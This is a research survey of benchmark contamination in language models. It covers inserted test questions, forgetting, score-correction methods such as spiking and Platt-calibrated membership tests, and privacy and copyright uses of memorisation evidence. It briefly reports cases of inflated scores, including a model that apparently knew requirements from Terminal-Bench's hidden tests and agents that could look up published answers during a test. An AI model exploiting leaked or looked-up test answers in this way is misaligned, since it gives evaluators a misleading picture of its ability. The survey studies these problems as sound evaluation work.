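Developers rarely train a second model without the test questions, so they estimate the effect from a single model. They search the corpus for each question and compare the model's accuracy on questions that match with its accuracy on the rest. Meta did this for Llama 3 and estimated gains of up to 8 points on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 14 points on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) recounts these estimates. The GPT-4 report concluded that contamination had very little effect overall.

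Such estimates depend on how a match is defined. *HRM-Text* (2026) describes a similar check on two small models. On the reading test DROP, the larger model had a significant advantage on matching questions when a match meant a shared run of 13 tokens, but not when it meant 20. It still scored 81.1 on the 5,904 questions with no overlap.

A more basic problem is that questions with matches in the corpus may differ from those without. For example, they may cover better-known topics and be easier for any model. Only randomly choosing which questions go into the corpus can rule this out.

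### Inserting the questions on purpose

In an early experiment, Magar and Schwartz (2022) inserted a sentiment classification test into pretraining data. Jiang and colleagues (2024) did the same with MMLU and three other tests, and found that inserted questions can raise scores. Bordt and colleagues set out to measure how the gain depends on model and corpus size, which neither experiment had shown.

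They combined seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and PIQA, and first removed near-duplicates, since all the usual benchmarks contain questions that repeat others or reveal their answers. They kept 10,000 questions out of the corpus and inserted others, with their correct answers, at random positions between 4 and 144 times each. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the "Chinchilla" scaling law. The table gives the accuracy in per cent. The paper gives the third level of repetition as both 32 and 36 copies.

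| Parameters | Not inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 or 36 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Training on four copies of the benchmark questions raised the largest model's accuracy by more than 15 percentage points, and the 774-million-parameter model gained about as much. A single copy of 10,000 questions would make up 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's corpus. The researchers estimate that one copy could add as much as three points.

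The gain shrinks as the amount of training data grows. With twice the Chinchilla amount of data, including 12 copies of each question raised the accuracy of the 124-million-parameter model by 18 points. With 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the same 12 copies produced no measurable gain, which is the reverse of the leaderboard case.

Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, which trained on seven times the Chinchilla amount of data. Four copies added about one point and 144 copies added 19, compared with about 15 and 43 points for the 1.6-billion-parameter model in the table. The two experiments also differ in architecture, corpus and question format, but the gap is large enough that the extra data probably explains most of it.

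This matters when comparing models in the same family. The Llama 3 models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 90 times the Chinchilla amount for the 8-billion-parameter model but less than twice the amount for the 405-billion-parameter model. If the pattern holds at that scale, which nobody has tested, the same contaminated corpus would inflate the largest model's score far more than the smaller models' scores, making the benefit of size look greater than it is.

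### Forgetting the answers

Bordt and colleagues traced the shrinking gain to forgetting. They inserted questions into one early stretch of a small model's training, then continued with clean text. After further training on the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, the model still did better on the inserted questions at every level of repetition. After five times that amount, the advantage had gone. When they continued training by repeating the same 100 million tokens, the model stopped forgetting, so forgetting requires new text.

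They found the same effect in OLMo 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Inserting four benchmarks four times each, partway through training, raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After another 25,000 updates, which were 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared. The 1-billion-parameter version, which has about a sixth as many parameters, needed about a sixth as many tokens to forget.

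One cause is weight decay, a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The share of an early update that survives until the end is

(1 − γ₁λ) × (1 − γ₂λ) × … × (1 − γ_Tλ),

where γ is the learning rate at each later update and λ the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each update removes 0.003%. After 100,000 updates only about 5% is left. Because the formula needs only the training settings, the researchers could apply it to models that they could not afford to train. They estimate that OLMo 7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. In their experiments, models forgot faster than the formula predicts, and weight decay was not the only cause.

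Models may not completely forget questions that were repeated many times. In the replication by Bordt and Pawelczyk, questions inserted 144 times early in training still had a significant advantage after further training on five times the Chinchilla amount. So did questions inserted four times, but not those inserted at the levels in between. The researchers attribute this uneven pattern to chance differences between the groups of questions.

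### When the model has to write the answer

All seven benchmarks in these experiments are multiple choice. A model answers correctly if it gives the right option a higher probability than the others, so a small increase in that probability can be enough. A model that has to write out a solution must get every step right.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on corpora with up to 3,162 copies of the test set. With up to ten copies, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test set, but at around 100 copies they jumped to the maximum. A hundred copies are about 140 million tokens, or 2% of the largest model's corpus and 20% of the smallest's. No developer would leave that much of one benchmark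 in a corpus by accident, although larger models would probably need fewer copies.

The likelihood of the test set changed much earlier than the score did. With one copy, almost all the models predicted the reference solutions better than a clean model could with unlimited computation, according to the researchers' scaling law. The law may not hold at that extreme, but the comparison shows that a benchmark can leave a clear trace in a model without raising its score. A positive contamination test is therefore not by itself evidence that the score is inflated.

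The gain also depended on how the researchers generated the answers. Models trained on 1,000 copies did well with greedy decoding. Switching to random sampling cut their scores by a factor of up to 40, to the level of clean models, because one wrong token can take the model off the memorised solution. It only halved the scores of models trained on ten copies or fewer. Sampling disrupted longer solutions more than short ones.

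### Do the gains carry over to other questions?

Wei and colleagues inserted test questions into Hubble's corpus and found higher accuracy after a single copy. This held for HellaSwag, PIQA and PopQA, a trivia test where the model has to write the answers. The effect is stronger than Bordt and Pawelczyk found with four copies, but these Hubble models had trained on only 100 billion tokens, or about 12 tokens per parameter for the larger model.

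Accuracy mostly did not improve on questions that the researchers had left out of the training data. It rose slightly for PopQA and in some versions of HellaSwag, and fell for WinoGrande, a test in which the model chooses which of two words fills a blank. WinoGrande's questions come in pairs that differ by a word or two and have opposite answers. An invented example is "The jug did not fit in the cupboard because the ___ was too tall", paired with the same sentence ending in "too small". The researchers inserted only one question from each pair, and the models did worse on its partner than on questions from pairs they had not trained on. Presumably a model that has memorised "because the jug was too tall" also prefers "jug" when the sentence ends in "too small" and the answer is "cupboard".

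Changing the format had a similar effect. The researchers inserted some WinoGrande questions as completed sentences and others as multiple-choice questions. When they tested the multiple-choice ones as completed sentences, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Someone who tested only with completed sentences would conclude that the model had not benefited from these questions, although it had memorised them in multiple-choice format.

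The evidence on rewording is mixed. The Hubble models gained nothing from paraphrased MMLU questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the MATH problems or changed only the numbers, the scores of even their most contaminated models fell to nearly zero. But Yang and colleagues, cited by Bordt and colleagues, found that a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model gained more than 20 points from training on reworded questions.

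Singh also found gains that survive rewording, in the experiment with the strictest control. Each of 2,048 programming tasks shows a code and four possible values, only one of which makes the program work. The task does not reveal which, so a model that has not learned the answer can only guess. For each model and programming language, Singh fine-tuned two adapters (add-on sets of weights), one on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the rest, with 32 repetitions. Each task was thus tested with one adapter that had learned its answer and one that had not.

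Accuracy without the answers was about 25%, as expected from guessing. Learning the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, depending on the model (Mistral 7B or Gemma 4 31B) and on whether the task used SQL or Python. The gains were 3.2 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded the tasks, and 2.8 to 5.6 points when the structure of the data or the functions also changed. These figures are not a general estimate of how much training on benchmark questions inflates scores, because Singh used the adapters at less than half strength.

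The experiments differ in what the model has to remember. All versions of Singh's tasks use the same link between a code and a value, so the model has to recall the same link when a task is reworded. A solution to a MATH problem is long, and a small model that has memorised it as a string of tokens may not connect it to a reworded question. Yang's result suggests that larger models make this connection more easily.

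Training on one benchmark can also raise scores on another. When Bordt and Pawelczyk briefly trained a model on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, its accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge rose by 6.2 points. A developer could therefore remove every question of one test from the corpus and still get an inflated score because a related test remained.

### Why difficulty matters

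Contamination can raise a score only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. In a multiple-choice test, let the margin be the log-likelihood of the correct option minus that of the most likely wrong option. The model answers correctly if the margin is above zero. If training on a question raises its margin by t, the answer changes from wrong to right only if the margin was previously between −t and zero.

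Suppose a weak model already answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, another 150 lie within t of a correct answer, and the other 250 are out of reach. Training on all 1,000 adds 15 points. A strong model that answers 950 correctly can gain at most five points, even if training leaves a much larger trace. In the first table above, the larger models gained more from four copies because training left a bigger trace in them. With 144 copies, nearly every question was within reach. The largest model gained only 43 points, against 54 for the smallest, because it started higher.

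In Hubble, the models without inserted questions already scored above 96% on MUNCH, a test of metaphors, so contamination had little room to raise the score. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion clean tokens scored 28%. The paraphrase experiment used models of this size or smaller, trained on the same amount of data. They could hardly answer MMLU questions in any wording, so the result is weak evidence about models that understand the questions. Schaeffer and colleagues' results have the same limitation, because their small models solved almost no MATH problems without contamination.

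Ignoring difficulty can greatly exaggerate the effect of exposure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a probe that gives a base model (one without post-training) a few solved examples and a test question, and lets it keep writing. Some models then write out other questions from the same test, with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval, including a typo in one of them, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

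The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last of the four models tested. On GSM8K its score fell from 91.2 to 17.2. But this assumes that the model could not have solved any reproduced question without memorising it. Based on the published figures, ERNIE answered about 92% of the reproduced GSM8K questions correctly and about 86% of the others. If it would have solved 86% of the reproduced ones anyway, memorising them added about five points to its GSM8K score, not 74. The true gain could be larger, because the probe may have missed some memorised questions, which would raise the 86%.

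### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has faulty tests as well as contamination. OpenAI released this set of 500 software bugs in August 2024, and in February 2026 it advised against using the set in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

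OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, and found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. If a model could pass these only by knowing what the tests expect, its highest possible score by skill alone would be about 84%, three points above the record. Models may pass some faulty tests by luck, so the real limit is probably a little higher.

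Faulty tests lower every model's score, while exposure raises the scores of models that trained on the original fixes. Remembering the original fix helps most when a test checks for a detail that the task leaves out, so exposure could add up to 16 points on the faulty tasks alone. The closer a score gets to 100%, the more of it must come from memory or luck. Repairing the tests would remove the advantage on faulty tasks, but not the advantage on sound tasks that are too hard for the model to solve without memory. Measuring that remaining advantage would require a comparison with new bugs from similar projects.

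Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, labels the test "Flawed" on its benchmark page, *SWE-bench Verified*. It uses only the 484 tasks that it could validate on its own computers. In February 2026, it also made major changes to its scaffold, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. Scores from before and after that change may differ for reasons unrelated to exposure or test quality.

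### Exposure after pretraining

Post-training data can also include test questions, and few later updates remain to make the model forget them. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples gave an average score of 42.5% on six benchmarks, mostly competition mathematics. Replacing part of the data with three copies of the benchmarks, about 1,245 questions in all, gave 53.3%. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million clean examples gave 61.2%, so including the test questions raised the score by more than half as much as using 80 times as much clean data did. The test questions raised the score from 21.7% to 40.0% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, but left it at 77.5% on the 2023 AMC, an easier one.

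Exposure during reinforcement learning can be harder to detect, as the experiment by Dai and colleagues suggested. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* follows up an audit of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks have hidden tests. While solving 63 tasks, the model stated on nine of them requirements that appear only in the hidden tests, compared with one for its predecessor, Kimi K3. When asked to list its instructions, it stated such requirements on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with six for Kimi K3. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges, and the model listed all four ranges that the hidden test checks. This example is weak evidence on its own because a model could know the usual ranges from music textbooks, but general knowledge does not easily explain the large difference between the two versions.

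The same work reports scores on MaxxBench, which makes small changes to 89 familiar coding tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Without reference models, we can't tell how much of these drops is due to inflation, because the changed tasks may be harder for every model. ConStat's curve addresses this problem.

An agent with web access can also look up a published solution during the test. The answer then enters the model's input without changing its weights. The score would be too high, even though the survey's formula would count the question as unexposed, a search of the training corpus would find nothing, and a membership test would correctly show that the model had not trained on it. Testing the same agent on new questions whose answers are not online, or turning off its web access, would reveal the inflation.

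## Can a membership test correct a contaminated score?

Developers rarely train the counterfactual model that would show how far contamination raised a score. OpenAI responded to contamination in SWE-bench Verified by abandoning the benchmark and recommending SWE-bench Pro instead. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei and colleagues try to recover the clean score from the contaminated model itself. They run a membership test on every question and give less credit for answers that the model probably memorised. The method requires the developer to spike the data before training.

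### Spiking and calibration

A raw membership score, such as a question's Min-K%++ value, does not give the probability that the model trained on the question. Spiking makes the score interpretable. Before training, the developer takes a set of questions, randomly inserts some of them into the corpus a known number of times and keeps the rest out. After training, the developer runs the membership test on all the questions and compares the two groups' scores.

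Without the random choice, the groups could differ in date, subject or difficulty, as the WikiMIA pages did. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) concludes that only random insertion gives an exactly comparable control group. An approximate alternative is to commission a new benchmark that matches the original, as GSM1k matches GSM8K in human solve rate, number of steps and answer size. Most benchmarks have no such counterpart, and outsiders cannot insert anything into a finished model's corpus.

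Platt scaling then converts each score into a probability by fitting an S-shaped curve to the spiked questions:

P(contaminated) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × s + b))

Here s is the raw score, a sets how steep the curve is and b sets where it crosses 50%. The fit picks the a and b that make the known facts about the spiked questions most probable. Suppose s is the log-likelihood per token and the fit gives a = 4 and b = 8. A question with a score of −2 has a 50% probability of being contaminated. At −1.5 the probability is 88%, and at −2.5 it is 12%.

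These probabilities depend on how much of the benchmark is contaminated, as does the reliability of any positive result from a membership test. If the developer inserted half of the spiked questions into the training data but only 30% of the benchmark is contaminated, a fitted probability of 50% should be 30%. The developer rarely knows the true share in advance.

### Four estimates of the clean score

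For question i, let yᵢ be 1 if the contaminated model answered correctly and 0 if not. Let cᵢ be the calibrated probability that the question is contaminated, and qᵢ the probability that a clean model would have answered it correctly. For a benchmark of n questions, Wei and colleagues compare four estimates:

- **Naive:** (sum of yᵢ) ÷ n. This is the ordinary score, with no correction.
- **Inverse propensity weighting:** (sum of (1 − cᵢ) × yᵢ) ÷ (sum of (1 − cᵢ)). Each question counts less the more likely it is to be contaminated.
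- **Imputation:** (sum of qᵢ) ÷ n. This ignores the model's answers and uses only the predictions of what a clean model would have done.
- **Combined:** (sum of cᵢ × qᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) × yᵢ) ÷ n. This relies on the model's answer where the question is probably clean and on the prediction where it is probably contaminated.

The researchers get qᵢ from the confidence that a second language model gives to the correct answer. They use Platt scaling again to match this confidence to the clean model's results on questions that were not in the corpus.

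Here is an invented test of five questions, using the curve above and rounding c to one decimal place:

| Question | Log-likelihood per token | c | y | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | −1.65 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −2.54 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | −2.57 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −2.55 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 |

The naive score is 4 ÷ 5 = 80%. Weighting gives (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.9) ÷ 3.0 = 70%. Imputation gives 2.4 ÷ 5 = 48%. In the combined estimate, question 1 contributes 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, and the five contributions add up to 2.78, which gives 2.78 ÷ 5 = 56%.

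Suppose a clean model would have answered only questions 3 and 5 correctly and scored 40%. All four estimates are too high, the weighted one by 30 points. Weighting mostly discards questions 1 and 2, which were hard, so the score depends mainly on the easier ones that remain.

Suppose that questions 1 and 2 were easy and the clean model would have answered them too. Its score would be 80%, so the naive score is right. Weighting still gives 70% because it ignores difficulty. Even if the second model rates both questions at 0.7, the combined estimate is only 69%. Both corrections remove credit that the model would have earned without memorisation.

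The "Anti-Hack" score in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marks every reproduced question as wrong. This is an extreme version of the combined estimate, with c set to 1 for reproduced questions and 0 for the others, and q set to 0. If the model had reproduced questions 1 and 2, the score would be 40%, which is correct if those questions are hard but half the true figure if they are easy.

### The simulation

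Testing these estimates requires knowing the clean score, which is available because Wei and colleagues trained the Hubble models in clean and contaminated pairs. The correction experiment uses the 8-billion-parameter pair trained on 500 billion tokens. The researchers set aside about 4,000 questions, half of the total, for calibration and drew test sets of 500 from the other half. In each test set, 150 questions (30%) had been in the contaminated model's corpus. They repeated the draw 1,000 times for each setting and measured the typical error (the root-mean-square difference from the clean model's score on the same 500 questions).

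The table gives the errors on MMLU in percentage points. The membership test is Min-K%++, and the second model is Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. In the last three columns, the contaminated questions all had 64 or 256 copies, and the researchers chose these questions by how confident the clean model was.

| Estimate | Random, 1 copy | Random, 16 copies | Random, 64 or 256 copies | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
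|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 10.3 | 29.2 |
| Weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 4.1 | 22.3 |
| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 6.1 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 15.4 |

Under heavy random contamination, weighting halves the error and the combined estimate nearly removes it. When the contaminated questions are hard, the ordinary score is off by 29.2 points, close to the maximum of 30, so almost all of the 150 questions went from wrong to right. The combined estimate cuts that error only to 15.4 points. Imputation does better, at 10.5, because the combined estimate still gives some credit for memorised answers. When the contaminated questions are easy, the combined estimate is worse than the ordinary score, with an error of 11.2 points compared with 0.5.

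A developer would have to know which of these cases applies, but the membership test does not show this. The second model's predictions give some indication of difficulty, but they were least accurate at the extremes.

The simulation is cleaner than real use in that the researchers used the clean model's answers for the 350 uncontaminated questions, so that chance differences between two training runs would not count as errors. This also leaves out spillover, which is any change the inserted questions caused in answers to the others. Wei and colleagues regard spillover as part of the model's general ability and so think it needs no correction.

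### Why a weak membership test can be enough

With one copy per question, Min-K%++ distinguished contaminated MMLU questions from clean ones with an AUC of only 0.563, and comparing the model with its clean twin did no better (0.529). Failing to detect these questions has little effect on the score, however, because one copy barely changes the answers. The naive error is 1.8 points, or nine questions out of 500.

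Even a perfect test could hardly improve on that. If weighting removed exactly the 150 contaminated questions, the score on the other 350 would still differ by chance from the clean score on all 500, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. With 64 or more copies, the inflation is large, but the AUC is 1.000. Contamination is thus hard to detect mainly when it is too light to inflate the score much.

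Mistakes in a membership test also matter less when correcting a score than when accusing a developer of training on a particular book. The accusation depends on one verdict being right, but a score is an average, so giving one question too much weight can offset giving another too little.

The AUC is still a poor guide to how well a test corrects a score, because it measures only whether contaminated questions rank above clean ones, and the estimates need accurate probabilities. At 64 or 256 copies the ranking on MMLU was perfect, but weighting was off by 6.4 points when chance would explain only 1.5. One likely reason is that the calibration set also contained questions with a single copy, which flattens the fitted curve and gives heavily repeated questions too low a probability. Min-K% ranked MMLU questions slightly worse than Min-K%++ overall, yet weighting with it had a smaller error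 of 4.7 points at this level. On the trivia test PopQA, the error was 8.6 points with Min-K% and 18.2 with Min-K%++.

### Does the membership test do the work?

The other benchmarks complicate the picture. These are the errors under heavy random contamination, with the same membership test and second model as before:

| Benchmark | Naive | Weighting | Imputation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
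| WinoGrande (completed sentences) | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 5.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| PIQA | 5.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| PopQA | 24.0 | 18.2 | 1.4 | 9.1 |

Imputation, which uses no membership test, has the smallest error on three of the four. It does well because Platt scaling makes its average prediction on the calibration questions match the clean model's accuracy on them. The imputed score is therefore largely the one the developer already has from clean questions, adjusted for difficulty.

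Imputation needed several hundred clean questions to match weighting. A developer with 400 clean questions could instead use them as a new test and estimate the model's accuracy with a standard error of about 2.5 points. Correcting the score on the old questions is still useful for comparisons with the published scores of other models.

Weighting needed only about ten spiked examples, because Platt scaling has two parameters to fit. A score from a test of ten clean questions would have a standard error of about 16 points. Needing so few examples is the best argument for using a membership test, although weighting is the estimate that fails when the contaminated questions are unusually hard.

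The results also depend on the second model. On MMLU under heavy random contamination, the combined estimate had an error of 1.6 to 2.0 points with three of the four models tried, but 9.6 points with Llama 3.1. Wei and colleagues report the best-performing pair of predictors as their main result, but a developer without a clean twin could not have identified that pair in the same way. Checking each candidate's predictions on extra clean questions would probably have revealed the problem with Llama 3.1, whose average bias on MMLU was 6.8 points, compared with about one point or less for the others.

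### Correcting without spiking

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) introduced a simpler rule, which drops every question above a cut-off and needs no spiking. For each possible cut-off, it estimates the performance gain by subtracting the score on the remaining questions from the score on the whole benchmark. It divides this gain by the standard error of the score on the remaining questions and picks the cut-off with the highest ratio.

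Meta used a version of this rule for Llama 3, based on matching text in the corpus. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 52% of the Natural Questions benchmark counted as contaminated, with virtually no effect on the score. On MMLU-Pro, so many questions matched that Meta could not make a good estimate of the gain from contamination. A membership test is therefore useful even to a developer with the full corpus, because it measures what the model retained, which text matching does not.

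Wei and colleagues applied the rule to Min-K%++ scores. It usually marked about 60% of the questions as contaminated, twice the true share. Under heavy random contamination, it increased the error from 5.3 to 6.5 points on PIQA and from 5.8 to 8.0 on HellaSwag. On MMLU it reduced the error to 2.1, lower than with weighting. However, the paper reports the same six error values for WinoGrande as for MMLU, so one of the two sets is presumably a copying mistake.

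Other researchers try to repair the model instead of the score. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) changes how a contaminated model produces its answers to try to match a clean model's performance. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) reports that earlier methods that alter the model itself often need an uncontaminated model as a reference, and describes a method that does not. Checking whether a repair has reached the clean score still requires a clean model or randomly inserted questions.

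### Calibrating on other texts

A developer can't insert questions from every benchmark into the training data, so Wei and colleagues tested whether calibration on one kind of text works for another. They calibrated Min-K% on inserted and held-out Wikipedia passages, then used it to weight benchmark questions. Under heavy contamination, the error on MMLU fell from 13.1 points to 5.5, almost as low as the 4.7 from calibrating on MMLU itself. On PopQA it fell from 24.0 to 5.8, lower than when they calibrated on PopQA's own questions. On HellaSwag it barely fell, from 5.8 to 5.4.

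Under light contamination, the Wikipedia calibration raised the error from 0.9 to 5.7 points on HellaSwag and from 1.8 to 3.6 on MMLU. Calibrating Min-K%++ on Wikipedia left every error the same as without correction, which happens when all questions get the same weight. The researchers attribute this to the way the score adjusts to each dataset. The conference version, *Spiking the training data to adjust for test set contamination*, states that the calibration will "decently transfer", which fits heavy contamination and Min-K% but little else.

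### What the simulation leaves out

All the contaminated questions in the simulation are exact copies, but real leaks often are not. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, describes an educational website that had published much of MMLU's electrical engineering section with answers and explanations. Web copies like these often differ in formatting from the originals, so a search for matching text misses some of them. A model trained on a reworded copy may show little sign of exposure when tested on the original wording but still have learned the answer, since the gains Singh measured survived rewording. A membership test would then give the question a low probability of contamination, and the correction would leave the inflated score in place. Hubble's results don't show how often this happens, because its models learned nothing useful from paraphrased MMLU questions.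 Wei and colleagues suggest training new pairs of models with other forms of contamination.

Membership tests are likely to fail in the same way on questions the model sees during reinforcement learning, because that training can raise accuracy without making the reference solution more probable. Inserting known examples into the pretraining corpus would not calibrate a test for that stage.

Weighting also needs some clean questions in the benchmark. If a whole benchmark leaks evenly, every question gets about the same weight and the score stays inflated. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 158 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so at best weighting would leave only the other six for judging the model. The combined estimate would then depend almost entirely on predictions from another model. Spiking similarly requires that the questions a developer holds out are not already in the corpus from another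 source. The Hubble team searched its corpus to rule this out, which few developers would do for each benchmark.

The largest pair of models in the simulation is far smaller than current commercial models. Only a developer can spike a corpus, but Wei and colleagues propose that developers publish the spiked texts so that auditors can calibrate their own tests without access to the rest of the corpus. A developer who did this could publish a lower score than a competitor with the same contamination and no correction, so developers have little reason to go first. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls for contamination-adjusted scores to become standard practice, which would remove this disadvantage if leaderboards enforced it.

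## Do evaluation, privacy and copyright need the same evidence and remedies?

Evaluators, rights holders and people whose details are in the training data can all start from the same measurements of a model, but they have to prove different things. A weak membership test can help to correct a benchmark score, but it is useless to a novelist who wants to prove that a company trained on her book. A remedy that helps one group may also do nothing for another.

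### What each party has to show

An evaluator needs to know by how many points exposure to the test questions raised a model's score. Finding the questions in the corpus does not answer this, as Meta's check of Natural Questions showed.

People in the training data can be harmed if someone extracts personal facts about them from the model, or uses the model to learn that they were in a particular dataset. Disclosing membership is harmful mainly when it reveals something sensitive about the person. Knowing that someone's blog post was in a crawl of the public web matters little. But if a hospital fine-tunes a model on the records of its HIV patients, anyone who can establish that a person's record was used learns that person's diagnosis.

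A rights holder needs evidence that the developer copied a work, or that the model can reproduce it. Courts have so far disagreed about how much reproduction matters.

Each purpose also needs its own match rule, and rules based on long runs of words miss too many leaks of personal facts. Satvaty and colleagues describe a rule based on entities such as names and numbers. Under this rule, a model has memorised a link between entities in a training text if prompting it with only some of them makes it output others. In their example, the training data contains "John Smith's phone number is 012345678", and the model later writes a sentence about calling John Smith and dialling that number.

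The tolerable false-positive rate depends on what follows from a mistake. A developer who checks a model for personal data before release can accept many false alarms, because each one costs only some further checking, while a missed leak may harm a real person. An accusation against a company needs a much lower rate. The formula for the reliability of a positive result, solved for the false-positive rate, shows how low:

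false-positive rate < true-positive rate × prior ÷ (1 − prior) × (1 − s) ÷ s

Here s is the certainty the court requires. An ordinary US civil case asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, so s is 50%. Suppose a test catches 3.8% of members, as the plain reference ratio did in OLMo 2, and the prior probability of membership is 10%. A positive result then meets the 50% standard only if the test wrongly flags fewer than 0.42% of comparable non-members. For 95% certainty, the limit is 0.022%. With a prior of 50%, the limits rise to 3.8% and 0.2% respectively. The real limits are stricter, because a threshold that flags fewer non-members also catches fewer members.

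| | Evaluator | Person in the data | Rights holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to show | How many points exposure added | That others can extract or infer personal facts or membership | That the developer copied the work, or that the model reproduces it |
| Unit | A whole benchmark | One person, across every text that mentions them | One work or a catalogue |
| Match rule | The question with its answer, in any wording | A link between a person and a fact | A long run of the same wording, in any format |
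| Tolerable false-positive rate | Fairly high, if errors cancel out | High for a developer's own checks, low for an accusation | Low, often well below 1% |
| Harm | Misleading comparisons between models | Disclosure of private facts | Unlicensed copying and lost income |

Tong and colleagues list software code as a separate case, in which a model may output passwords or code that breaks a licence. The table covers both, since a leaked password is a disclosure and a copied function is a copyright matter. But code is so regular that membership tests wrongly flag a lot of it, so the rights holder's low limit on false positives is harder to meet.

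### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not cover anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to argue that a trained model is anonymous. If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the developer broke the law by training it on personal data. National data protection authorities judge these claims case by case, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates them, has advised them on how to do this.

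According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person whose data went into training: that someone extracts their personal data directly from the model, and that someone obtains it by querying the model, deliberately or by accident. Data protection authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", including the time and money an attacker would need and the technology available. Better extraction methods can therefore change whether a model counts as anonymous. For example, searching for near-verbatim continuations found many passages that the standard test had missed.

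The EDPB treats membership inference as one reason to doubt claims that a model is anonymous, since a model may allow inferences about its training data even though it holds no separate records. It also lists membership inference among the attacks developers should test, along with attempts to infer personal attributes and to make the model recite its data, but it sets no AUC or error rate that a model must meet. Its two-part test concerns extraction and output, so it remains unclear whether a successful membership test alone would defeat a claim of anonymity.

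Averages are poor evidence under this test because it protects every person individually. Detection depends heavily on the number of copies, so a developer could report an AUC close to 0.5 over the whole corpus for a model that still outputs a few people's phone numbers. Results for the most repeated and most distinctive personal details would be more informative. The EDPB adds that withstanding a set of known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

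Developers should also document the ratio of training data to parameters. A high ratio shows that the model cannot have stored most of its data, but it may still have memorised data about a particular person.

The burden of proof falls on the developer. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the developer took effective measures, it can conclude that the developer has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. In a copyright infringement suit, the burden is usually on the author, and a developer who keeps few records makes the author's case harder. The opinion is guidance and does not decide whether any particular model is anonymous, but the authorities are supposed to take "utmost account" of it.

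### Reproduced text in court

GEMA, a German collecting society for music rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, including "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) ruled mostly for GEMA in November 2025. In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court held that lyrics memorised in a model's weights are a copy under German law, whether or not the chatbot ever prints them.

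GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o simple questions, such as what a given song's lyrics were, without web search. Some of the chatbots ran with instructions describing them as experts who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them in full. The answers contained altered versions of the lyrics. The judges found that comparing the output of such simple prompts with the originals was enough to establish memorisation.

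The comparison had to show only that the weights still held the lyrics, which is less than most authors have to prove, because the judgment records that the lyrics were in OpenAI's training data. A control, such as asking the same questions about songs released after the models were trained, would still have made the evidence stronger. Refrains also exaggerate the match, since a chatbot that gets the first refrain right can copy its own output for the others.

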